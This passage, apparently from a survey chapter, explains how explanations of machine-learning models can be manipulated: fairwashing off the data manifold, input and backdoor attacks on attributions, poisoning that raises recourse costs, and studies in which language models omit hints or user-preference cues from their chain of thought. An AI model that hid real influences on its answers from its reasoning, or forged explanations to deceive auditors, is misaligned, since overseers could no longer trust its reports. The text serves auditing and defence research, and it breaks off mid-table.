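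An explanation can also change without any such aim, because a method is unstable or because two methods disagree, as SHAP and LIME did in their rankings for the toy lender. But a provider that reruns SHAP with new random samples until income drops out of the explanation is manipulating the explanation through s.

Explanations can also manipulate people without any change to the computation. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a driving route, then had software agents recommend another, typically longer one. One agent gave a long, entirely truthful account of things like traffic signals and topography that contained no useful information about the routes. This agent and one that compared its route only with worse ones succeeded over 43% of the time. An agent that made false recommendations with no explicit explanation succeeded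 10.7% of the time. All but six participants changed their choice at least once. *When AI Persuades* (2026) considers attackers who reword an explanation so that users accept a wrong answer, also without changing the model's computation. These attacks leave f, x, D and s the same, so they fall outside the definition and checking those four inputs would not reveal them.

### Three ways to classify the cases

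Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks by what the attacker controls, which can be the input, the model or the whole system, and then by whether the attacker preserves or alters the prediction and the explanation. They leave out the combination that preserves both, because nothing has happened. Baniecki and Biecek list ten common attacks according to which object changes and what stays approximately the same. The two classifications agree on most attacks on the input but put some others in different places:

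| What the attacker does | Noppel and Wressnegger | Baniecki and Biecek |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons the training data | Model manipulation, by an indirect route | Data poisoning (in training) |
| Selects convenient reference rows | No separate category; closest to system manipulation | Data poisoning (biased sampling) |
| Deploys a model that discriminates against real people but treats the artificial inputs used by SHAP and LIME fairly | System manipulation | Adversarial model |
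| Leaves the model alone and describes it with misleading rules that match its predictions | System manipulation | Trust manipulation |

The biggest difference concerns data. In Noppel and Wressnegger's formal notation, an explanation method takes the model and the input but no reference data, so there is no obvious way to represent an attack on the reference rows. Baniecki and Biecek call both kinds of data attack "poisoning", although only an attack on the training data changes the model. An auditor who looks for poisoning by comparing the current model with an earlier copy could detect that change but would miss an attack that changed only the reference rows.

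Tekkesinoglu's classification first distinguishes unintentional deception, which results from the limits of methods and from human factors, from intentional deception through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Inventing an explanation without computing one would presumably count as fabrication. The careless analyst fits this classification much better than the technical ones. Baniecki and Biecek's formula for biased sampling requires only that the data change and the explanation change with them, so an honest mistake satisfies it too. But knowing the intention wouldn't tell an auditor which of the four inputs to inspect, so the two approaches are most useful together.

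### Why identical predictions allow different explanations

Attackers would have far less room if a model's predictions on real cases determined its explanations. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, as x₁ from the application form and x₂ from the tax return, and the two figures are always equal. It could then use any of three models:

| Model | Gradient for x₁, x₂ | SHAP shares of x₁, x₂ (marginal version) |
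|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1, 0 | −10, 0 |
| f = x₂ | 0, 1 | 0, −10 |
| f = 1000x₁ − 999x₂ | 1000, −999 | −10,000, +9,990 |

The shares are for an applicant on £30,000 in a population that averages £40,000. All three models give this applicant a score of 30, and they agree on every other real applicant too, because the third model's weights, 1000 and −999, add up to 1. The scores differ only if someone submits an applicant with two different incomes. For £30,000 on the form and £31,000 on the tax return, the scores are 30, 31 and −969.

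Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose each case has D features (here D is a number, not the reference data), but real cases vary in only d independent ways. They then lie on a d-dimensional surface, called the *data manifold*, inside the much larger space of conceivable inputs. For the two incomes, D is 2, d is 1 and the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂. For any model g whose derivatives are bounded, and any target explanation, there is another model that gives exactly the same outputs as g on the manifold but has a gradient close to the target:

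mean squared error ≤ d / D

The predictions on the manifold determine the gradient in the d directions along it, but not in the other D − d directions, which lead away from all real cases. The attacker can choose the gradient's components in those other directions freely. Anders and colleagues scale the numbers so that each of the d fixed components contributes at most 1 to the total squared error. The others contribute nothing, so the total is at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound d/D.

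If images with 1,000 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the error would be at most 0.02, and the attacker would have almost complete control over the explanation. But if the toy lender's applicants vary freely in income, debt and job tenure, then d and D are both 3. The real cases then determine the whole gradient, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an attacker any control over the explanation.

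Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that discriminates against women. Its model gives gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, a weight of 0.9, and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as an input, and these are always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender now looks unimportant.

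A weight of −1,000 would probably make an auditor suspicious, and the trick also depends on exact data. If an applicant's recorded tax were wrong by 0.01 on the model's scale, the score would shift by 10, while the difference in score between a man and a woman is 1.8. The bank could be subtler by adding the expression ten times instead of 1,000. The weights would then be 0.9, 4.1 and −10, and gender would still rank last.

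No such formula exists for neural networks, so Anders and colleagues trained manipulated models that matched the original outputs as closely as possible while moving the explanations towards a target. On three standard collections of small images, they made the heat maps show the number 42 whatever was in the picture. The maps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

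This freedom exists even when the provider is honest. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation uninformative if, for any finite sample of cases, it rules out no pattern of predictions that the applicant's own prediction had left possible. They prove that the marginal version of SHAP is uninformative when two features are always equal and the model may be any function that is constant on each cell of a grid and has an average output of zero. The gap between predictions and explanations is therefore not manipulation in itself, though it can conceal manipulation.

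### What projecting explanations onto the data repairs

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data manifold. With two equal incomes, the only direction along the manifold raises both by the same amount. After this projection, the gradients of all three models become ½ and ½. In the bank example, the original and manipulated models both get about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the discrimination is visible again. Conditional SHAP has a similar effect because it uses only plausible combinations of features. It gives each of the two incomes a share of −5 under all three models.

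The projected heat maps of the original and manipulated image models also looked alike. An attacker who knows about the projection could train a model to defeat it, but when Anders and colleagues tried this, the projected explanations were considerably more robust than ordinary ones.

The method assumes that real cases lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the data have features, and that someone can find this surface. Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set, which works only if those neighbours are close enough. In one of their three image collections the neighbours were too far away, so the team had to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Training it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that when a method stays on such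 a surface, someone must check that the additional model is valid. The estimate also depends on data, and a provider that supplies the data has another opportunity to influence the result.

Projection also discards information that an auditor may want. Suppose the law forbids the lender to use tax returns. The projected gradient is ½ for each column, whether the formula uses the permitted one or the forbidden one. It correctly describes how the score varies among existing applicants, but it can't show which column the lender uses. This would matter as soon as the two figures differed for someone. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in language models, where projection removed much of the useful signal from a tool for reading a model's internal states.

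Limiting the model is another way to narrow the gap. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there are limits on how steep the model can be and how fast its slope can change between similar inputs. But the recipient has to know that these limits exist, and a provider that keeps its model secret may be unwilling to prove it.

Both approaches help only against an attacker who changes how the model behaves on inputs unlike real cases. Projection doesn't undo poisoning that raises the approval threshold, because that changes the rule for real applicants. It also doesn't stop the toy lender from swapping its reference group. If that lender's three features vary freely, projection has nothing to remove, and the swap still changes income's share from −10 to 0.

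## Changing the input that is being explained

The bank in Anders and colleagues' example hid its discrimination by changing its own model. Someone who cannot change the model can still change x, the case they submit. Suppose an AI system flags fraudulent websites, and an analyst reads its explanation before taking a site down. A fraudster who can't avoid the flag could alter the site so that the explanation points to something harmless and the analyst dismisses the warning. Mia and Pritom (2025) describe this kind of risk in *Explainable but Vulnerable*. Pesce and colleagues describe a medical version, in which corrupted patient data lead to the right diagnosis but the wrong cause, so the doctor prescribes the wrong treatment.

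### How a small change can alter an attribution

An attacker who wants a particular false explanation r looks for an altered input x′ that, in simplified notation, minimises

γ × (distance between E(x′) and r) + (1 − γ) × (penalty for changing the prediction)

without changing any feature by more than a small limit ε. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the explanation relative to the prediction. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, use an objective of this kind.

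If the explanation is a gradient, this can't work on the toy lender's formula, because the gradient is 1, −2 and 3 for every applicant. The attacker needs a model whose slope changes over short distances. Suppose a badly trained version of the model adds a small ripple:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years + 0.1 × sin(40 × (debt − 12))

The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.1 points, so it hardly affects decisions. But the slope for debt is now −2 + 4 × cos(40 × (debt − 12)), which swings between −6 and 2. The refused applicant can get a very different explanation by changing two figures slightly:

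| | Original application | Altered application |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £30,157 |
| Debt | £12,000 | £12,079 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient for income, debt, years | 1, 2, 3 | 1, −6, 3 |

In the original explanation, job tenure is the most important feature, and more debt appears to raise the score. In the altered explanation, debt is the most important feature, and more of it appears to lower the score.

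The reason is geometric. All the applications that score 12 form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. On a flat surface the perpendicular points the same way everywhere, but on a sharply curved one it can turn a long way within a short distance. If C is the largest second derivative along the way, which measures how fast the slope can change, then for a change in one feature

change in slope ≤ C × distance moved

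C is 0 for the original formula. With the ripple, C is 0.1 × 40² = 160, so moving the debt by 0.079 could change the slope by at most about 12.6. The actual change is 8.

SHAP is much harder to manipulate here. It compares the applicant's debt with the reference data instead of measuring the slope, so debt's share would change by less than 0.2 points. More complicated models can lack this protection because their features can interact, so changing one feature can alter the shares of others.

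According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou published the first attack of this kind in 2019. They moved an image step by step in the direction that changed its explanation fastest, while keeping the total change small and the predicted class the same. Also in 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the heat map spelled out "This explanation is manipulated". They blamed geometry in their paper's title, and later proposed a defence that follows from this. It rounds off the sharp corners in the functions a network is built from and penalises large second derivatives, which lowers C.

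### Attacks on music, photographs and security data

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked three detectors of AI-generated music using 100 recordings. They used two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which produce heat maps of the frequencies in a recording over time. Their objective has a third part, a penalty for added noise loud enough to hear over the music. They had full access to the detectors, which they needed to calculate how a change in the sound would affect each explanation.

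The heat maps changed while the detectors' verdicts stayed the same, but it is hard to tell how much the maps changed. Kitłowski and colleagues combine the change in the heat map, the unchanged verdict and the sound quality into a single score, and report only how the detectors and attacks rank on it. The detector SpecTTTra resisted best and AST resisted worst, but the ranking doesn't show how often the heat maps changed enough to mislead someone.

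They describe the noise as inaudible, but they used software rather than listeners to judge the sound. On one quality scale, the median scores were high, between 4.15 and 4.89 out of 5. On another, PEAQ, 0 means the change is imperceptible, −2 slightly annoying and −4 very annoying. The median was −0.41 for one detector but −2.00 and −2.55 for the other two, so a careful listener might well have noticed the noise.

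Pesce and colleagues assumed much less access. Their attacker can submit images and see the resulting predictions and explanations, but not the model's weights. The attack blends in faint traces of another photograph, from the class that the model considers second most likely. They tested it on two image classifiers and compared it with random noise. These are the results at one of the weaker settings, for a version of SHAP designed for neural networks:

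| Classifier | Change in explanation from the attack | Change from random noise | Change in the model's confidence from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.1 points |
| ViT-B16 | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.1 points |

The percentages give the total change across all pixels relative to the size of the original explanation. The attack clearly works on ViT-B16. On ResNet-18 it did little better than noise at this setting, and when it altered the fewest pixels it did worse than noise, changing the explanation by 11.5% compared with 15.1%. The ResNet-18 result is therefore mainly evidence that the explanations are unstable, which is a problem even without an attacker. This attacker also can't choose what the new explanation will show.

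Mia and Pritom tried six attacks on data about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. Two of the six alter the case being explained, and Mia and Pritom classify these as available to anyone, including ordinary users who can only submit cases and see the results. Neither worked well:

- *An attack on SHAP* searched for altered feature values by trial and selection. The rankings of the features before and after had a correlation of at least 0.92 in every test, where 1 means that the order did not change. Some of the altered values were also unrealistically high.
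- *An attack on gradient-based explanations* succeeded for 8% of the 50 online shops they tried and for none of the cases in the other three datasets. In a successful case, it gave a web domain a length that was not a whole number.

The gradient attack had a reported success rate of at least 97.5% on different malware data. No code had been published, so Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the attack from its description, and their version may have been weaker. Tables are also harder to attack than pictures. The attack could change only three numerical features of an online shop, whereas even a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Tiny changes to thousands of numbers can add up to a large effect. The attacks that altered the model or the reference data were much more successful on the same four datasets.

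People with a reason to alter an input often lack the access that the strongest attacks require. For example, someone who uploads AI-generated songs usually can't inspect a streaming service's detector, unless the service uses a model with public weights. The service has full access, but it has easier ways to get the explanation it wants, such as changing the settings or the reference data.

### Does adversarial training protect explanations?

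The usual way to defend predictions against altered inputs is *adversarial training*. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered examples. Formally, they choose the model's parameters θ to minimise

the average, over the training data, of max loss(θ, x + δ, y)

where y is the correct label and the maximum is over all small changes δ. Hahnemann and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested whether this also protects explanations. They compared it with *explanation-aware* adversarial training, which adds a penalty if an altered image gets a different explanation, and with two methods that stabilise explanations without training on real attacks.

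The experiments used small neural networks that sort tiny photographs into ten classes, and explained their predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps. The attacker had full access to the networks and could adapt the attack to each defended one, but could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker tried to make the heat map show a square without changing the prediction. Seven people judged sample heat maps to determine how closely one had to resemble a square to count as a successful forgery.

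| Type of defence | Name | Accuracy on unaltered images | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.9% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% |
| | TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% |
| | MART | 74.6% | 0.1% |
| Explanation-aware adversarial training | X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% |
| | X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| | X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| | RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| Stabilising methods | ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% |
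| | CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the forgeries, although it ignores explanations. Most of the explanation-aware versions failed, and they took up to six times as long to train. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that the extra effort currently brings little or no benefit. X-TRADES was an exception in this test. It blocked forgeries as well as ordinary adversarial training did, and it reduced accuracy by less than 4 points instead of 12 to 17. But when an attacker targeted the predictions, this X-TRADES network classified only 9.6% of the altered images correctly, compared with 41% to 49% for the networks with ordinary adversarial training.

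Hahnemann and colleagues don't know why the ordinary method works so well. The reason may be geometric. If small changes to an image can't change a network's output very much, the output probably curves less around that image, so the explanation can't change as much either.

A loss of 12 to 17 percentage points in accuracy means at least one extra mistake in every nine images, which few hospitals would accept in exchange for more reliable heat maps. The experiment also covers only one explanation method and one small type of network, so the results may not hold for large models or for tables of applicant data.

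Protecting the explanation also doesn't help against explanation-preserving attacks. Under these attacks, the networks with ordinary adversarial training classified only 31% to 38% of the altered images correctly, although their heat maps barely changed.

### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. People often read it as an account of how the model reached that answer. It is difficult to check, because no formula determines what the text should contain. Researchers get around this by planting an influence they already know about:

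1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of these cases have reasoning that mentions the hint or its influence.

The acknowledgement rate is the result of step 4 as a share of the cases in step 3. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that a supposed expert's opinion or the position of an option could sway a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning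 that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear connection to model size. Across the models, the rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

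These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in 2025. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed. For hints about a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% when another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% under a procedure that started with a keyword search. A keyword search doesn't distinguish reasoning that only mentions the professor from reasoning that says the professor's opinion decided the answer.

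Coincidence can also affect the count, because a model may change its answer for some other reason and happen to choose the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,506 answers that hints had changed:

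| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Not all of the 55.4% are failures, because a brief answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out many things. But a lender that sent applicants only the final answer would withhold the part most likely to reveal an improper influence.

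Real influences are often less obvious than a planted hint. For example, a model that works as an agent may come across its user's political views in an email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models questions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of what the user would prefer. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than checking for a mention. Their main measure is

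unstated adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, unstated adoption is 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

Every model stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they received a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues left out cases in which the model already took a firm position without any sign of the user's preference, but some of the matches counted as unstated adoption may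 still be coincidence.

### How an omission differs from a distorted attribution

An attack on an attribution leaves the prediction the same but changes the explanation when it shouldn't change. The forged heat map still gives every part of the image a value, but the values are misleading. In a hint experiment, the prediction changes and the chain of thought omits the reason, even though every statement in it may be true.

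Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and a broker adds a note to one saying that the applicant is a friend of the branch manager. The model approves the loan, and its written explanation cites the applicant's steady income and modest debts. Both claims are true, but nothing in the explanation shows that the note existed. An attribution that covered the whole application would have to give the note a score, so an auditor would see that the note was part of the input even if the score were wrong.

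*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is reasonable if faithfulness only requires the statements in an explanation to be true of the model, in which case the reasoning about the loan could be faithful but incomplete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, by which the prompt P must influence the answer A through the chain of thought C:

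- faithful: P → C → A
- unfaithful: P → A, a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning

If the note influenced the approval through such a shortcut, the explanation would be unfaithful even if every sentence in it were true. Under either definition, the omission is serious for an auditor who wants to know whether the approval was improper.

An explanation can omit an influence on the decision without anyone attacking the model, but people can exploit the omission. If the broker expects the model to act on the note without mentioning it, the broker can use the note to change the decision while leaving a respectable explanation in place. This is the text equivalent of an explanation-preserving attack on a heat map. The usual check for a forged attribution, making small changes to the input to see whether the attribution changes, wouldn't reveal the note's influence. The auditor would have to remove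 the note and run the model again.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) delete part of a question, such as a hint, and record whether a model's answer changes and what it becomes. They then train a language model to predict both. Its explanations are counterfactuals that are easy to check, such as "without the hint, the answer would have been C".

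They also trained models to predict the effects of changes inside a network and to describe what its internal features represent. In general, models explained themselves better than other models explained them. For the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, a retrained copy of the same model scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B, a model from another developer, scored 70.3. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 77, so a model may only need to be similar to the one it explains. The retrained copy is also a separate model from the one that made the decision, so its explanations are post-hoc and can be wrong like any others.

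This method still requires someone to ask about the right part of the input. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint experiments mostly test one known influence on one kind of behaviour. It cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. A model that answers yes both times must have given at least one bad argument, but the contradiction doesn't show what led to those answers.

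## Changing the training data

Someone who alters a single application can change one explanation. Someone who alters the training data can change the explanation of every later decision, including decisions about people who haven't applied yet. The learning procedure A turns the altered data T′ into a different model, and the explanation method then describes that model:

E(A(T), x, D, s) → E(A(T′), x, D, s)

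The application, the reference data and the settings can all stay the same. As with the approval bar that rose to 23, the new explanation can still pass a faithfulness test. (Baniecki and colleagues' data poisoning attack on partial dependence changes only the reference data and never retrains the model.)

### One false record on a line

Suppose a lender describes each applicant by a single number and uses a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which finds the most similar past case and repeats its outcome. The data contain two past applicants, one refused at 2 and one accepted at 6. The decision boundary lies halfway between them, at 4, so a new applicant at 2 must move 2 units to be accepted.

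An attacker now adds a false record of a refused applicant at 4. The boundary moves to 5, halfway between 4 and 6, and the cost of recourse rises from 2 to 3. In general, if r is the highest refused case, a the lowest accepted one and x the applicant,

cost of recourse = (r + a) / 2 − x

The attacker can therefore raise the cost by increasing either r or a:

| Change to the training data | Highest refused case | Lowest accepted case | Boundary | Cost for the applicant at 2 |
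|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Add a refused case at 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Add a refused case at 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Delete the accepted case at 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The last row assumes that the lender had also accepted someone at 8. That record did not affect the boundary while the case at 6 was in the data. Deleting a genuine record has the same effect here as adding a false one, and it leaves no false record to find.

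If the attacker can only add refused cases below 6, the cost can get close to 4 but can't go above it, because the classifier still accepts anyone who matches the genuine case at 6.

The attack also makes the lender refuse applicants between 4 and 5, whom it would previously have accepted. If only 2% of applicants fall in that range, accuracy can drop by at most 2 percentage points. An attacker can therefore damage explanations the most, with the least loss of accuracy, where few real applicants are close to the boundary.

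A classifier's boundary is harder to move with one record when the classifier uses more neighbours. Suppose it takes a majority vote of the three nearest cases, and the lender refused people at 0, 1 and 2 and accepted people at 6, 7 and 8. The boundary is again at 4. Adding one false refusal at 4 moves it only to 4.5, but adding two moves it to 5.5.

### Attacks on the cost of recourse

Artelt and colleagues tested whether someone could do this to more realistic models. They added false records of people just across the decision boundary, where a counterfactual would tell a refused applicant to go, and labelled those records with the unfavourable outcome. After retraining, the change that the counterfactual would have recommended is no longer enough to get a favourable outcome. The attacker must be able to add labelled records and compute counterfactuals for the model, but doesn't need to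 control how the developer trains it.

They used three public datasets. One covers 442 diabetes patients, another 1,000 German credit applicants, and the third 1,994 sets of American social and economic data that a model uses to predict whether a crime rate is high or low. On each, they trained a linear support vector machine (which separates the two outcomes with a flat boundary), a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a neural network. They explained the unfavourable predictions with four methods:

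- *Nearest* returns the closest training example with the desired outcome.
- *DiCE* looks for several close counterfactuals that differ from each other.
- *FACE* looks for a plausible counterfactual that can be reached through areas where real cases are common.
- *Proto* steers the search towards a typical case with the desired outcome.

The table gives the median rise in the cost of recourse, measured as the sum of the changes to all the features. The percentages show how much false data Artelt and colleagues added.

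| Dataset | Model | Nearest, 10% | DiCE, 10% | FACE, 40% | Proto, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Support vector machine | 4.94 | 7.59 | −0.91 | 8.33 |
| | Random forest | 3.56 | 4.90 | 2.35 | 6.05 |
| | Neural network | 1.06 | 1.93 | 2.36 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | Support vector machine | 2.28 | 2.23 | −0.03 | 2.46 |
| | Random forest | 0.64 | 0.91 | −0.24 | 1.84 |
| | Neural network | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.60 | 1.24 |
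| Crime | Support vector machine | 9.81 | 9.45 | 15.24 | 14.22 |
| | Random forest | 4.32 | 6.85 | 11.17 | 13.65 |
| | Neural network | 5.18 | 6.65 | 11.81 | 9.04 |

The cost rose in 33 of the 36 combinations, and adding more false records generally made the rise larger. The rises are absolute, so a rise of 10 on the crime data, which have 100 features, isn't necessarily more serious than a rise of 5 on the credit data, which have seven.

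All three failures involved FACE, which also needed the most false data. Artelt and colleagues suggest that methods that produce only plausible counterfactuals may be more stable. But using such a method isn't a reliable defence, because the costs under FACE rose by more than 11 for every model on the crime data.

Artelt and colleagues used DiCE to construct all the false records, but the records also raised costs under the other three methods, so an attacker doesn't need to know which counterfactual method the lender uses. A 2025 revision of the paper also applies the attack to a system that detects events in water distribution networks.

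### Effects on accuracy and protected groups

The models became less accurate as the number of false records grew. Accuracy fell most when the attack targeted everyone and less when it targeted a subgroup or one person. The nearest-neighbour example suggests that this is because raising everyone's cost means moving the whole boundary, which changes the decision for anyone between its old and new positions. An attack on one person has to move only a small part of the boundary.

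Artelt and colleagues tried the attack on individuals only with the neural network and the diabetes data, because they had to poison the data and retrain the model separately for each person. The attack increased how much the targeted people would have to change to get a different prediction.

Artelt and colleagues also attacked one protected group at a time, defined by sex in the diabetes and credit data and by race in the crime data. They tried to widen the gap between how much people in each of two groups would have to change to get a better decision. The gap widened in 35 of 36 combinations, but in seven of these by less than 0.25. This attack usually needed more false data than the attack on everyone, up to 50% for Proto. The researchers think this is because the groups overlap. If men and women have similar incomes and debts, a false record that moves the boundary for women will often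 move it for men too.

This could still matter in an audit for discrimination. A lender might approve men and women at the same rate while refused women have to make much larger changes than refused men to get a loan. An auditor who compared only approval rates would miss the difference. Even an auditor who found the difference couldn't conclude that someone had poisoned the data, because Artelt and colleagues often found considerable gaps between the groups before any attack.

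### Why outlier detectors miss the false records

One obvious defence is to search the training data for suspicious records. Artelt and colleagues tried two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, and judged them on two measures:

- *precision*: the share of flagged records that are false
- *recall*: the share of false records that the detector flags

The detectors' precision was often reasonable, but both had lower recall than a baseline that flagged records at random, at a rate equal to the true share of false records. If 10% of the records are false, this baseline finds about 10% of them.

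The detectors look for unusual records, but the attack uses ordinary ones with misleading labels. In the nearest-neighbour example, an applicant at 4 is ordinary and only the refusal is misleading. To find it, someone would have to check the outcome against another source, such as the original loan file, or keep a record of where each training example came from.

In a seminar talk, Artelt (2024) asked which training samples are responsible for the average cost of recourse and what happens if someone removes them. An auditor could similarly retrain the model without a suspicious batch of records and measure the cost again. In the example on the line, removing the false refusal at 4 would lower the cost from 3 to 2. But removing a genuine refusal at 4 would have the same effect, so the test measures how much influence a record has, not whether it is false.

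### Who could add enough false records?

Artelt and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so they trained on four fifths of the data at a time, or about 800 of the 1,000 credit records. Adding 10% therefore means at least 80 false records, and adding 40% means at least 320. One person could easily type 80 records, but getting them into a lender's training data would be harder.

Lenders usually train their models on whether past borrowers repaid. To change that data, an outsider would need dozens of people to take out loans and then default, which would be expensive and would probably attract attention. An employee with access to the database could change it much more cheaply, as could a company that sells credit data to the lender.

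The three datasets are also small, and the experiments don't test whether poisoning a model trained on a larger one would take the same share of false records. If it did, an attacker would need 100,000 false records to poison a model trained on a million. An attack on one person or a narrow group might need far fewer, since the false records would have to outweigh only the genuine records similar to the target's.

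The lender itself already has access to the training data because it chooses what to include. Without adding any false records, it could leave out successful borrowers from a group it doesn't want to serve. Rejected applicants from that group would then have to make larger changes to be approved.

### When attributions change too

Poisoning can also change attributions, since these depend on what the model has learned. *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé, 2025) studies a group of drones that must decide which of them should team up to observe a location. A random forest predicts the best team from the drones' positions. The researchers generated 10,000 simulated solutions to train it, then added false GPS positions and poor choices of team.

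With 40% false data, the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 63%. They compared the average SHAP values for 100 test cases with those from the clean model:

| Share of false data | p-value for the difference in SHAP values |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.0005 |
| 40% | 0.0007 |

A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference was significant at 30% and 40% but not at 20%, although Asadi and colleagues call it significant at every level.

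They propose using such shifts to detect poisoning. The attacker wants the drones to cooperate badly, and the changed explanations are a side effect that could reveal the attack. But the method needs a clean model for comparison, and a lender that had one could use it instead of the poisoned model. It is also unclear how much SHAP adds to an ordinary accuracy check when the poisoned model is already making so many more mistakes.

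The results are weak evidence that anyone could use this kind of poisoning to manipulate attributions deliberately. An attacker would have to choose false records that changed the explanations well before they changed the model's accuracy.

### Backdoors that change only the explanation

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a developer or attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called a *trigger*. The trigger might be a small sticker in a photograph or a slight change to the figures in an application. If f is the honest model, f′ the model with the backdoor, t the trigger and r the explanation that the attacker wants, an explanation backdoor aims for

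- f′(x) ≈ f(x) and E(f′, x) ≈ E(f, x) for ordinary inputs
- E(f′, x + t) ≈ r for inputs with the trigger.

In the attacks on individual inputs described earlier, the attacker has to find a suitable alteration for each input. An attacker who plants a backdoor during training can use the same trigger on many inputs. An auditor who tests thousands of cases without the trigger will see correct predictions and normal explanations.

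The trigger can also change both the prediction and the explanation. In 2023, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger built image classifiers in which a trigger changed the predicted class and made the heat map highlight a different part of the image, away from the trigger. Someone who used the heat map to investigate the prediction would look in the wrong part of the image.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models whose counterfactual explanations offer much easier recourse after a slight change to the input. A provider could apply this change only to a favoured group. To an auditor testing the original applications, recourse would seem similarly difficult for different groups, but members of the favoured group would receive advice that was easier to follow.

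This is possible because many methods search for a counterfactual step by step, and the result depends on where the search starts. Suppose a model on the same line as before gives its lowest output at 1.95. To the right, its output rises gently and reaches approval at 6. To the left, it rises steeply and reaches approval at 1.5. A search that always moves uphill gives these results:

| Starting point | Direction of the search | Counterfactual | Cost |
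|---|---|---|---|
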